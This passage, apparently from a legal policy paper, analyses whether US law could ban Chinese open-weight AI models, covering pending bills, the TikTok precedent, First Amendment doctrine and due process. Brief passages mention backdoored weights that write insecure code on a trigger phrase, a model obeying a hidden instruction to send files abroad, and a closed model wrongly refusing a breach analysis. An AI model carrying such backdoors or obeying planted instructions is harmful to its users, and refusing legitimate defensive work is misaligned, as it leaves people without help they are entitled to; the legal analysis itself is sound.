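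If Kimi K2.5 were on the list, that definition would make Cursor's Composer 2 a restricted model. It might also cover an American model that contained none of Moonshot's weights but had been trained on Kimi's answers. It could be very hard to determine whether a derivation was "substantial", especially for distillation.

Divestiture suits open-weight models less well than it suited TikTok. ByteDance could sell its US business, but DeepSeek has already given its weights away. If an American company bought DeepSeek, it would control future models, but the files already released would stay the same. Congress could offer another way to avoid a ban, such as independent testing or hosting without foreign connections, but the law would then set a safety standard rather than regulate ownership.

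### Bills aimed at AI itself

No bill before Congress copies the TikTok law for model weights. The closest bills use import controls, purchasing rules, taxes and sanctions. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed two bills from 2025, Senator Hawley's import ban and the No Adversarial AI Act, as having gone no further than introduction. Two House bills, the *Deterring Adversarial Access to Americans’ Data Act* (2026) and the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would affect private companies.

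| Bill | Who would feel it | Wording that matters for weights | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban (S. 321) | Anyone importing Chinese AI | Covers software and technology but does not name weights | Sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee, January 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142, S. 2177) | Federal agencies | Covers AI that foreign adversaries produce or develop | Introduced in both chambers, 2025 |
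| Adversarial-access tax bill (H.R. 7509) | Businesses that use the technology | "Foreign adversary-controlled technology" | Sent to the House Ways and Means Committee, 11 February 2026 |
| Model-theft bill (H.R. 8283) | Foreign firms that copy American models | Concerns copying from closed American models, not the use of weights | A House committee approved an amended version, 22 April 2026 |

Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), goes furthest. It would prohibit the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, beginning 180 days after enactment. Its definition covers anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, including software, memory chips, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services built for AI. The import provisions do not mention weights,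 but the definition also includes any "related good, tool, or service", so it would be hard to exclude a model file. TechInformed (2025) concluded that the bill would stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek's R1, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The broad definition creates odd results. Intellectual property includes any copyrighted work, so on a literal reading an American who downloaded a Chinese researcher's paper on training methods could be importing prohibited AI property. The ban also depends on where a model was built, not on who owns it. A model from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would fall under it, while one that Alibaba trained entirely in Singapore might not. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could stifle American innovation and damage the technical dominance it was meant to protect.

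The import provisions also have a large gap. They do not prohibit using or possessing a model, so companies could collect weights during the 180 days and keep them. After that, a download from an American server might not count as an import. The bill leaves such questions to the Commerce Department, which would have 90 days to write regulations.

The No Adversarial AI Act has support from both parties but applies only to federal agencies. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced it in the House, and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced it in the Senate, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). It would require a federal council to compile a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the White House budget office would publish. Because the list is based on who made the AI, it could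 include an open-weight model that runs entirely on government servers.

Of the 2026 bills, the tax bill comes closest to restricting private use. It would deny certain tax credits and deductions to businesses that use technology under a foreign adversary's control, without making the technology illegal. Because businesses sign their tax returns under penalty of perjury, this rule might uncover hidden use better than a ban that depended on inspectors. Its effect on a company running a downloaded Qwen model would depend on the meaning of control. If it meant control over the technology during use, the company could argue that Alibaba had none. If control over the developer were enough, the company would lose the tax benefits.

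Representative Bill Huizenga's model-theft bill might affect American users indirectly. It would have the government identify entities in China and Russia that improperly copy American models and consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them under IEEPA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A listing would not affect downloads, but sanctions that blocked all dealings in Moonshot's property could stop a cloud company from signing Moonshot's licence. Such sanctions would also revive the disputes over foreign property and informational materials that a new statute could avoid.

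Later proposals were milder toward private companies. In September the House advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. This would pressure American software companies that sell to the government but would not restrict their other customers. The two House chairmen's November report recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but did not ask for a general ban (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

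### What happened after the TikTok law took effect

The TikTok ban took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day and returned after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, although no sale was under way to justify the extension the law allowed. He delayed enforcement again in April and June and twice in September.

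Apple and Google did not return TikTok to their app stores until 13 February, after the Justice Department wrote to them. In letters that the government later released under the Freedom of Information Act, Attorney General Pam Bondi argued that the law did not apply where it would interfere with the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, and that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would do so. In some of the letters, she also wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over violations during the periods of non-enforcement.

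Rozenshtein rejected both claims. He argued that the promises would probably not bind a later administration. Federal law generally allows five years to sue for a civil penalty, so the government could sue over a February 2025 violation until February 2030, a year after the next president takes office. The company could cite the letter in its defence, and a court might think it unfair to punish someone for relying on the attorney general's written word. But the possible penalty is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a small chance of losing would be a serious risk.

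Rozenshtein considered the constitutional argument even weaker. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let a president disregard a statute on foreign affairs, but that case concerned the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign states and their borders. Congress has the power to regulate foreign commerce. The department also claimed that its reading of the law avoided a constitutional conflict, but courts adopt a reading for that reason only when a statute is ambiguous. Congress had specified a single 90-day extension and the conditions for it, which leaves little room for an unwritten exception.

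On 25 September 2025 Trump approved a plan for a sale and withdrew a 2024 memorandum that had delegated the president's powers under the law to the attorney general. The sale closed in January 2026, when a joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's threshold for control. The venture planned to retrain a recommendation algorithm licensed from ByteDance. It is doubtful that this arrangement ended all cooperation on the algorithm, but the law lets the president decide whether it did. Karl Bode, in Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’ Will Soon Be Mirrored* (2026), called the sale protectionism that did nothing for security or privacy, and expected the government to treat Chinese AI the same way.

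The TikTok law helped produce a sale, and its penalties kept TikTok out of the app stores for 25 days even though the president had promised not to enforce them. A similar law for AI might therefore make Amazon or Hugging Face comply before any prosecution began. But it would give the government much less leverage over Chinese developers, because ByteDance had a valuable American business to save, while Alibaba earns nothing when Airbnb runs Qwen.

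In the TikTok law, Congress ordered the attorney general to investigate violations and pursue penalties, but let nobody else enforce the ban. A future law could let state attorneys general or private parties sue, although OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a reason to use it against cheaper competitors. Federal courts would require any private plaintiff to show an injury of its own. If only the attorney general can sue, enforcement could depend on a president's negotiations with Beijing, as the shelved blacklist of Chinese firms did.

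Delaying enforcement would also do more lasting damage to a ban on weights than it did to the TikTok law. If the government had ended its pause on that law, Apple, Google and Oracle could have cut off the app within days. If it suspended a ban on Chinese models for a year, companies that downloaded one in that time would still have working copies when enforcement resumed.

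## Whether a ban would violate the First Amendment

A ban on Chinese models would have to comply with the First Amendment whether it came from Congress or the Commerce Department. Courts do not read the amendment to bar every law that affects speech. A judge reviewing a ban on Kimi K3 or Qwen would ask whether it burdens speech, whose speech it burdens, and how strong the government's reason must be. No court appears to have decided these questions for model weights.

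Lawyers have argued most about whether model weights are speech. If they are not, and the ban does not otherwise burden anyone's speech, the government need only show that the ban is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, which it can almost always do.

### Are weights speech?

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government tried to control encryption software as a military technology. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) compares that effort with the present campaign against Chinese models. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. A federal judge held that the paper and the program's source code, the version that people write and read, were both speech. The judge also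 suggested that the First Amendment protects object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs.

On appeal, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly did not decide whether object code is also protected. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The best-known ruling that code can be speech therefore has no legal force, though other judges have borrowed its reasoning.

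In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, and remarked that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would have the same protection as one in English. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it conveyed.

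Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases establish only that code can be speech when people use it to communicate. He says people use weights to make a machine run, and even a skilled engineer learns nothing by reading billions of them. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech, because every object conveys information about itself, so by that logic everything would be speech.

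Rozenshtein was answering a comment submitted to a Commerce Department inquiry into open weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led the comment, with support from civil-society groups and academics, and warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment by hindering scientific discussion. In the same inquiry, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them.

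The argument about science is stronger than Rozenshtein allows, at least for some downloads. He answers that weights are mostly instructions to a computer, whatever scientific data they also contain. That describes Airbnb's use of Qwen well, but not a laboratory that compares two models' weights to find out whether one descends from the other, because its researchers study and discuss the numbers themselves.

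*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* distinguishes a model's algorithms from its weights. The First Amendment probably protects the training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. The weights are closer to object code. On this view, Moonshot's loading code has a stronger claim to protection than the 1.56 terabytes of weights it loads. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct, but allows that people may have a right to hear what a model produces.

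In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis also distinguishes algorithms from weights and argues that weights deserve more protection. Algorithms tell a computer how to do something, he points out, and courts have long given mere instructions limited protection. A language model's weights are data representing a vast body of human writing that the developer selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's, and Paradis thinks the developer's choice between them resembles an editor's.

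He does not see it as a problem that people can't read weights, since they can't read CD-ROMs either, and courts protect instrumental music even though it has no meaning that can be put into words. But Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that a CD-ROM plays back the work someone put on it, whereas a model writes something new in reply to each question. ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is. The three writers still accept that some laws on weights and outputs could be unconstitutional.

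In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026), the Third Circuit held that some computer code is speech but that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" is not. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing working guns, had challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The court did not decide whether the company's files were purely functional, because the company had not alleged enough facts and had turned down a chance to amend its complaint.

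According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the Third Circuit's ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, but those chances depend on how expressive a judge finds the code. The court refused to rehear the case in April, according to Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment protects code simply because it communicates something, or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness.

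Under the Third Circuit's approach, the outcome could depend on who sues. The Ohio company that sells a Qwen chatbot for tracking parcels would have to explain how its product is expressive. A university laboratory that studies Qwen's weights and publishes altered versions to demonstrate its findings could easily allege expressive use.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible advice for anyone drafting a ban, because a court can assume that the amendment applies and evaluate the government's reasons, as the Supreme Court did in TikTok's case.

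### Whose rights a ban would burden

Moonshot has the weakest First Amendment claim of anyone involved. In TikTok's case, the Supreme Court noted in a footnote that the First Amendment does not protect ByteDance's expressive activity to the extent that it occurs abroad, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. *Bigger than TikTok*, a law review essay, reads the Court as holding that ByteDance had no rights because it spoke only through an American subsidiary, but the footnote does not go that far. The essay is right that courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a foreign company that speaks directly to people inside the United States. Moonshot could argue that it did so by posting K3 on an American company's website.

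American companies have their own First Amendment rights. Justice Sonia Sotomayor had no doubt that TikTok's American company was engaged in expression when it compiled and curated videos. Hugging Face could say the same of its library, but it accepts almost anything its users upload, so a judge might decide that it stores models rather than curates them. It would have a stronger argument about the pages that accompany the weights, because the model descriptions, research papers and discussion on them are clearly speech. A ban that forced Hugging Face to remove those pages would therefore be much easier to challenge than one limited to the weight files. If Paradis is right, Cursor could also claim protection for the choices it made when it retrained Kimi K2.5. A cloud company that only sells access to K3 by the token has little expression of its own to defend.

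The user's claim may be the best, because it does not depend on the sender having any rights. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda", and deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American writer and publisher, sued after the Post Office detained a copy of *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck the law down without a dissent. Lamont could still read the magazine, but he had to ask the government for it first, and the justices thought many people would be afraid to ask.

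*Lamont* shows that Americans have a right to receive a work even if the Chinese government wrote it. But that right has limits where the government controls the border. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Court acknowledged their interest in hearing him, but held that a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for keeping him out was enough. Government lawyers would compare a ban on imported weights to the refusal of a visa. The comparison seems weak, because the Court relied on Congress's special power over who may enter the country, and a file of weights is more like a magazine than a visitor.

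Users face a harder problem because they want a model's answers rather than its weights, and scholars disagree about whether those answers are speech. Salib argues that no protected speaker communicates through them, so they receive only the weaker protection courts give to listening and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* disagrees and argues that most of the limits on AI outputs now under discussion would fail strict scrutiny. In *AI & the First Amendment*, slides posted on the Kentucky legislature's website, Coleman (2026) lists developers, deployers, sharers and users among the people the amendment protects.

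Even Rozenshtein makes an exception for users. He argues that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the file that runs the game is not itself speech, and that a restriction on weights might likewise be unlawful if it kept people from using a model. He added in 2024 that most people use closed models or cloud services and don't need the weights. That would not help the government defend a ban that also stopped American cloud companies from hosting Qwen and K3, because users would lose the cloud access he saw as a substitute.

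After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI's Dean Ball asked in a post who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring a First Amendment suit, and which facts would make the best case (reproduced in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). For a ban on weights, one good plaintiff would be a newspaper that runs Qwen offline to search leaked documents, so that its sources' material never leaves the building. Its use serves speech directly, and a hosted American model would not protect its sources in the same way. The government would answer that the newspaper could download an American open-weight model. That is a fair answer, but having this alternative would reduce the burden on the newspaper's speech without removing it.

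### The tests, and what the Court did with TikTok

If a court finds or assumes that a ban burdens speech, it must choose which level of scrutiny to apply. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that single out speech for its subject or message. Such laws are presumptively unconstitutional, and the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, which burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The law must advance an important government interest that is also unrelated to content, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government often loses under strict scrutiny and usually wins under intermediate scrutiny, so the choice of test tends to determine the outcome.

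In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. The law mostly regulated who could own TikTok, and the justices knew of no case that treated a regulation of corporate control as a direct restriction on expression. They accepted that an effective ban would burden 170 million users, but thought the law's focus on a foreign adversary's control might change whether the amendment applied. Only Justice Sotomayor would have held that the amendment applied.

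The Court applied intermediate scrutiny partly because the provisions aimed at TikTok mention no topic or viewpoint, and TikTok could not have escaped them by showing different videos. The government's main reason for them, keeping Americans' personal data from China, also had nothing to do with the videos. Laws that single out one speaker usually make judges suspicious, because officials may be targeting what that speaker says. The Court allowed it here because of TikTok's special characteristics, namely a foreign adversary's ability to use its control over the platform to collect personal data on a vast scale.

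The Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. TikTok's app could read a user's whole contact list, and Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over the data it held. The company argued that Beijing was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court gave substantial deference to Congress's prediction that it might. TikTok also proposed less restrictive measures, such as disclosure and limits on data sharing. The justices replied that intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means, and they stressed that the ban was conditional because a sale would end it.

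The government also defended the law on the ground that China could secretly steer what Americans saw by adjusting TikTok's recommendation algorithm. TikTok replied that this was an objection to content and therefore required strict scrutiny. The Court declined to decide whether it was. It upheld the law on the data collection concern alone, concluding from the record that Congress would have passed the law for that reason even without the concern about the algorithm. The House report on the bill had dealt overwhelmingly with data, and no legislator seems to have disputed the risk from data collection.

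Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content neutral. He thought the Court was right not to endorse the argument about manipulation, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". He voted to uphold the law because he thought spying on Americans, unlike speaking to them, justified a drastic remedy, and because officials had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok.

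The D.C. Circuit had also upheld the law, but it assumed that strict scrutiny applied. The majority found that the government had compelling interests in preventing both data collection and covert content manipulation. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have applied only intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment without adopting the majority's view of manipulation. A challenge to a similar law on AI models would start in the D.C. Circuit, whose judges might still find their colleagues' reasoning persuasive.

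The justices, who had heard argument only a week before ruling, warned against reading much into their decision and emphasized "the inherent narrowness of our holding". A law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

A ban on WeChat failed the same test in 2020. Commerce had placed much the same restrictions on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app with about 19 million regular US users, as on TikTok. The commerce secretary said the app would, for practical purposes, be shut down. Users brought the case, not WeChat's owner, Tencent. The Northern District of California's *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020) describes Elaine Peng, who ran a mental-health charity for Chinese communities. Many of the people she served were elderly or spoke little English. She had tried to move them to other apps, but most could not switch.

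Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban the day before it was due to take effect. She found "serious questions" about whether it violated the First Amendment and thought a mistake would hurt the users more than the government. She called the government's general concerns about China "considerable", according to Engadget's *Judge blocks US ban on WeChat app downloads*, but found much less evidence about WeChat itself. U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2020) reports that she concluded the ban would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. She noted that the government could have taken narrower steps, such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

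Beeler's ruling was preliminary and binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has since shown more deference to the government on national security. The ruling also depended on facts that a Qwen user could not match. Peng's clients had no other way to reach the charity or its records, while a developer who loses Qwen can usually switch to another model after some work. But neither the WeChat ban nor a ban on weights offers an option, such as a sale, that would let people keep using the product.

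### Data theft

The data argument would justify restricting DeepSeek's own app, since the company is subject to the same Chinese laws as ByteDance and people type things into chatbots that they would not post on TikTok. A ban on the app and the developer's API would almost certainly survive intermediate scrutiny, particularly if the law let an independent American operator take over the service.

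The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok ban because TikTok's "very operation" in the United States raised the concern about data. That argument fails for a copy of Qwen on a server in Ohio, which sends nothing to Alibaba. The special characteristic that justified singling out TikTok was continuing control over a stream of personal data, which Alibaba does not have here.

The government could reply that code supplied with a model might open outside connections, or that a model able to run other programs might follow a hidden instruction to send files abroad. Reviewing the code and blocking network access would address both risks. Intermediate scrutiny gives the government some latitude, but banning the weights entirely would burden far more speech than a rule about connections and would hardly make anyone's data safer. If a court treats the weights or their use as speech, the data-security argument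 probably would not justify a ban on local copies.

Because Moonshot is accused of distilling American models, the government could also cite the content-neutral purpose of protecting property. The court in *Corley* upheld an order that protected film studios' copyrights from software. But that software was itself the tool for breaking the films' copy protection, whereas an Ohio retailer that runs K3 does not copy anything from Anthropic. A court might accept that closing the American market deters distillation, but it would ask why sanctions on Moonshot were not enough.

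### Hidden flaws and cyber misuse

The government would have a better chance if it argued that the weights themselves contain hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code when a particular phrase appears. A rule against such models would target what they do, as the order in *Corley* targeted what the DVD program did, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Preventing sabotage is clearly an important interest. Although Alibaba loses control of a model once it is downloaded, the Chinese connection also matters because Chinese officials could have influenced the company during training.

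The outcome would then depend on the ban's scope. A rule that kept untested Chinese models out of power stations and hospital systems would very likely survive, because it would apply where a hidden flaw could do the most harm and would leave researchers and ordinary users free to run the weights. A rule that also barred Airbnb from using Qwen to summarize support calls, or a student from running it on a laptop, would be much harder to defend.

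In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's no-entry zones around abortion clinics, partly because the state had not tried narrower measures that worked elsewhere. The Court distinguished *McCullen* in its 2025 TikTok decision because nobody had shown that the government ignored narrower measures already proven against apps like TikTok. The government already uses a narrower measure for Chinese models. It has carried out a preliminary assessment of K3, which Just Security cites as proof that reviews of Chinese open models are feasible. A ban that let a model back in after it passed such an assessment would offer a way out similar to the TikTok law's, which let the app avoid a ban through a sale.

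Officials might instead stress that anyone can use open weights to break into computers. Reason reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that such models may be riskier than closed ones because it is hard to apply guardrails or monitor their use, and a developer cannot withdraw the weights after release. This reasoning is content neutral, but it applies equally to open models from Google and Meta, since a model's Chinese origin gives a criminal no advantage. The Court held in TikTok's case that the government need not solve every part of a problem at once, but it had already found a good reason for treating TikTok differently. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law on violent video games and said that singling out one medium without a persuasive reason raised serious doubts about the state's real purpose. A ban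 on Chinese weights that rested only on cyber misuse would raise the same doubts.

Such a ban would also take a tool away from cybersecurity defenders. According to Just Security, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse its 2026 breach only after the safeguards of a closed American model mistook its request for a hacking attempt.

Testing every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from, would remove the objection about singling out Chinese developers. Amodei and Just Security both favour this. But requiring developers to get official approval before publishing would be a prior restraint, the kind of speech restriction that courts distrust most. Bernstein's first victory was against such a licensing requirement.

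Courts have upheld some licensing schemes when the standards are clear, decisions come quickly and a judge can review them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* lists these safeguards, adds that the government should have to justify any refusal, and notes that content-neutral schemes may not need all of them. For Chinese weights, officials could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring a test before a company sells a product built on the model, without restricting publication of the weights. The public could still read, study and share K3 while its commercial hosts waited for a result.

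Some safety tests examine a model's answers, for example whether they include usable instructions for making a biological weapon. A judge might treat a ban based on those answers as content based. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and advice to foreign terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to teach peaceful methods. A rule limited to knowledge like how to make a biological weapon could probably pass strict scrutiny if the tests were sound.

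### Censorship and propaganda

Chinese developers shape their models to suit Beijing's political rules. Companies must submit public AI services to China's internet regulator for content review, and Paradis describes developers removing "problematic" material from training data and building lists of sensitive keywords. A member of Congress might reasonably object to millions of American students learning about Tiananmen Square from such a model, but a law written to prevent that would restrict the model because of what it says. The law would face strict scrutiny wherever a court found protected speech. It would also closely resemble the law in *Lamont*, which made it harder for Americans to receive material because it was Chinese propaganda.

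The government's best reply would be to argue, following the D.C. Circuit's TikTok opinion, that the law targets an adversary's hidden control over what Americans see and does not penalize any particular view. That argument was plausible for TikTok, whose owner could change the feed every day without anyone outside noticing. But Alibaba cannot change a copy of Qwen after someone has downloaded it. Researchers can test a downloaded copy repeatedly and publish what they find, and companies can retrain it to answer differently. A court would probably doubt that a ban was necessary when users can find and correct the bias.

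Disclosure would also work better here than it would have for TikTok. Gorsuch rejected warnings in that case because they would not have helped people whose details were in someone else's phone. A locally run model does not expose other people's data in this way, and labeling an assistant as based on Qwen would give users what they need to judge its answers. A compulsory label itself burdens speech, but since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have applied a lenient test to requirements that businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. The disclosure rule that the Treasury and the White House science office were considering in November would therefore probably survive.

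Congress would probably have more than one motive, as it did with the 2024 TikTok law, and a court might again ask whether it would have passed the law without its objections to content. For the TikTok law, the answer was easy because the House report dealt mostly with data. Congress could not rely on data in the same way to defend a ban on weights, because models run locally send none to China. The concern about hidden flaws would have to justify the ban by itself. Hearings on what DeepSeek says about Taiwan would make it easier for challengers to argue that Congress had really acted because of content.

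## What proof and procedure the courts require

A restriction that survives the arguments over IEEPA and free speech can still fail if officials did not prove their case or did not let the affected companies answer it. Courts have decided challenges on these grounds since 2014, mostly from companies with Chinese or Russian owners, and the government has won most of them.

The Administrative Procedure Act would govern a challenge to a Commerce order against Qwen. Under the Act, a judge sets aside an agency's order if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency usually fails this test by ignoring an important part of the problem or by giving an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. Its factual findings also need substantial evidence, which is enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. This standard is lenient enough that a judge can uphold the order even while thinking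 the agency probably got the facts wrong.

The agency has to meet that bar when it makes its decision, because the judge considers only the material the agency had and the reasons it gave at that time. If Commerce banned Qwen in March based on a weak memo and discovered a hidden flaw in May, its lawyers could not use the flaw to defend the March order, and Commerce would have to issue a new one.

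These rules do not bind the president or Congress. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Act, so a ban signed by the president would not be subject to this kind of review, although Commerce's orders carrying it out would be. Congress can legislate without compiling a record, but a court that applies the First Amendment will look for one. Challengers could still argue that either kind of ban was unconstitutional.

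Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer to officials' predictions about national security. Officials often have to act on incomplete information about what a foreign government might do, and judges know even less.

### Notice and secret evidence

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither the committee nor the president showed Ralls the evidence.

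In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. The law barred judges from reviewing the president's findings, but the court decided that they could still review the procedure. Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but not to the classified evidence. The ruling did not give Ralls the right to keep the wind farms, and the parties settled in 2015.

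The ICTS rules may fall short of the standard in *Ralls* because they give a company no right to see the government's file. An American company with property at stake could cite that case to demand the unclassified part of the file. Commerce could avoid the dispute by providing it.

A Chinese developer may have no due process claim. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional right to due process. DeepSeek might fall into that category if it only posted weights on a website. Moonshot would have a better claim once it signed revenue-sharing contracts with American cloud companies, because the contracts would be property in the United States. An Ohio company running a fine-tuned Qwen model has the clearest claim, but the ICTS rules may let Commerce notify only Alibaba, Qwen's developer. A rule covering a whole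 class of models would avoid much of this problem, since the Constitution does not require an individual hearing for everyone a general rule affects.

IEEPA expressly allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge but not to the other side, so the company's lawyers have to argue against evidence they have not read. Courts have accepted this, with some limits. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit ruled in the case of an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen under IEEPA. It held that officials should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the file. It also found that the mistake had not changed the result, so the charity gained little from the ruling.

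### Laws that name a company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that declare a particular person guilty and impose punishment without a trial. A statute that banned DeepSeek by name would invite a challenge on this ground. Judges ask whether the law's burden resembles historical punishments such as banishment or confiscation, whether it reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment, and whether the record shows that legislators meant to punish.

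In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software, and that December Congress banned it from the whole federal government. The government argued that the software had deep access to the machines it protected, that Kaspersky was based in Moscow, and that Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. Kaspersky objected that nobody had proved it had done anything wrong.

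In *Kaspersky v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress could remove Kaspersky's software from federal computers without proof that an attack had occurred, because it was protecting the computers rather than punishing the company. The probability of an attack and the damage it could do were enough. The court declined to decide whether the department had followed proper procedure in its earlier directive, since the statute would have kept Kaspersky out even if the directive had been struck down. A later statute can therefore keep a ban in place even if the original agency order was poorly supported.

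TikTok made the same argument against the 2024 law, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it as well. Companies have occasionally won with it. In 2002 the Second Circuit struck down a New York law that barred the utility Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the costs of a nuclear plant outage, because it punished the company for past conduct.

If Congress banned Kimi K3 because a flaw in it might endanger hospitals, it would be guarding against future harm, as it did with Kaspersky. If the hearings were mostly about Moonshot's alleged copying of Anthropic's models through distillation, the law would look more like a penalty for past conduct. Congress would also have decided a disputed accusation that courts normally try. The government could answer that closing the American market would discourage further copying, and it would probably win, but the case would be closer than Kaspersky's.

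### How much risk is enough

In *Huawei v. FCC* (2021), the Fifth Circuit rejected Huawei's challenge to a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule that barred telephone and internet companies from spending the commission's subsidies on equipment from suppliers that threatened national security. The FCC had provisionally named Huawei as one of these suppliers. It relied on Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist the state's intelligence work, a congressional investigation, and the judgment of other agencies. The court was satisfied that the FCC had drawn on agencies with security expertise and was not making foreign policy by itself. It declined to review the provisional label because that decision was not final.

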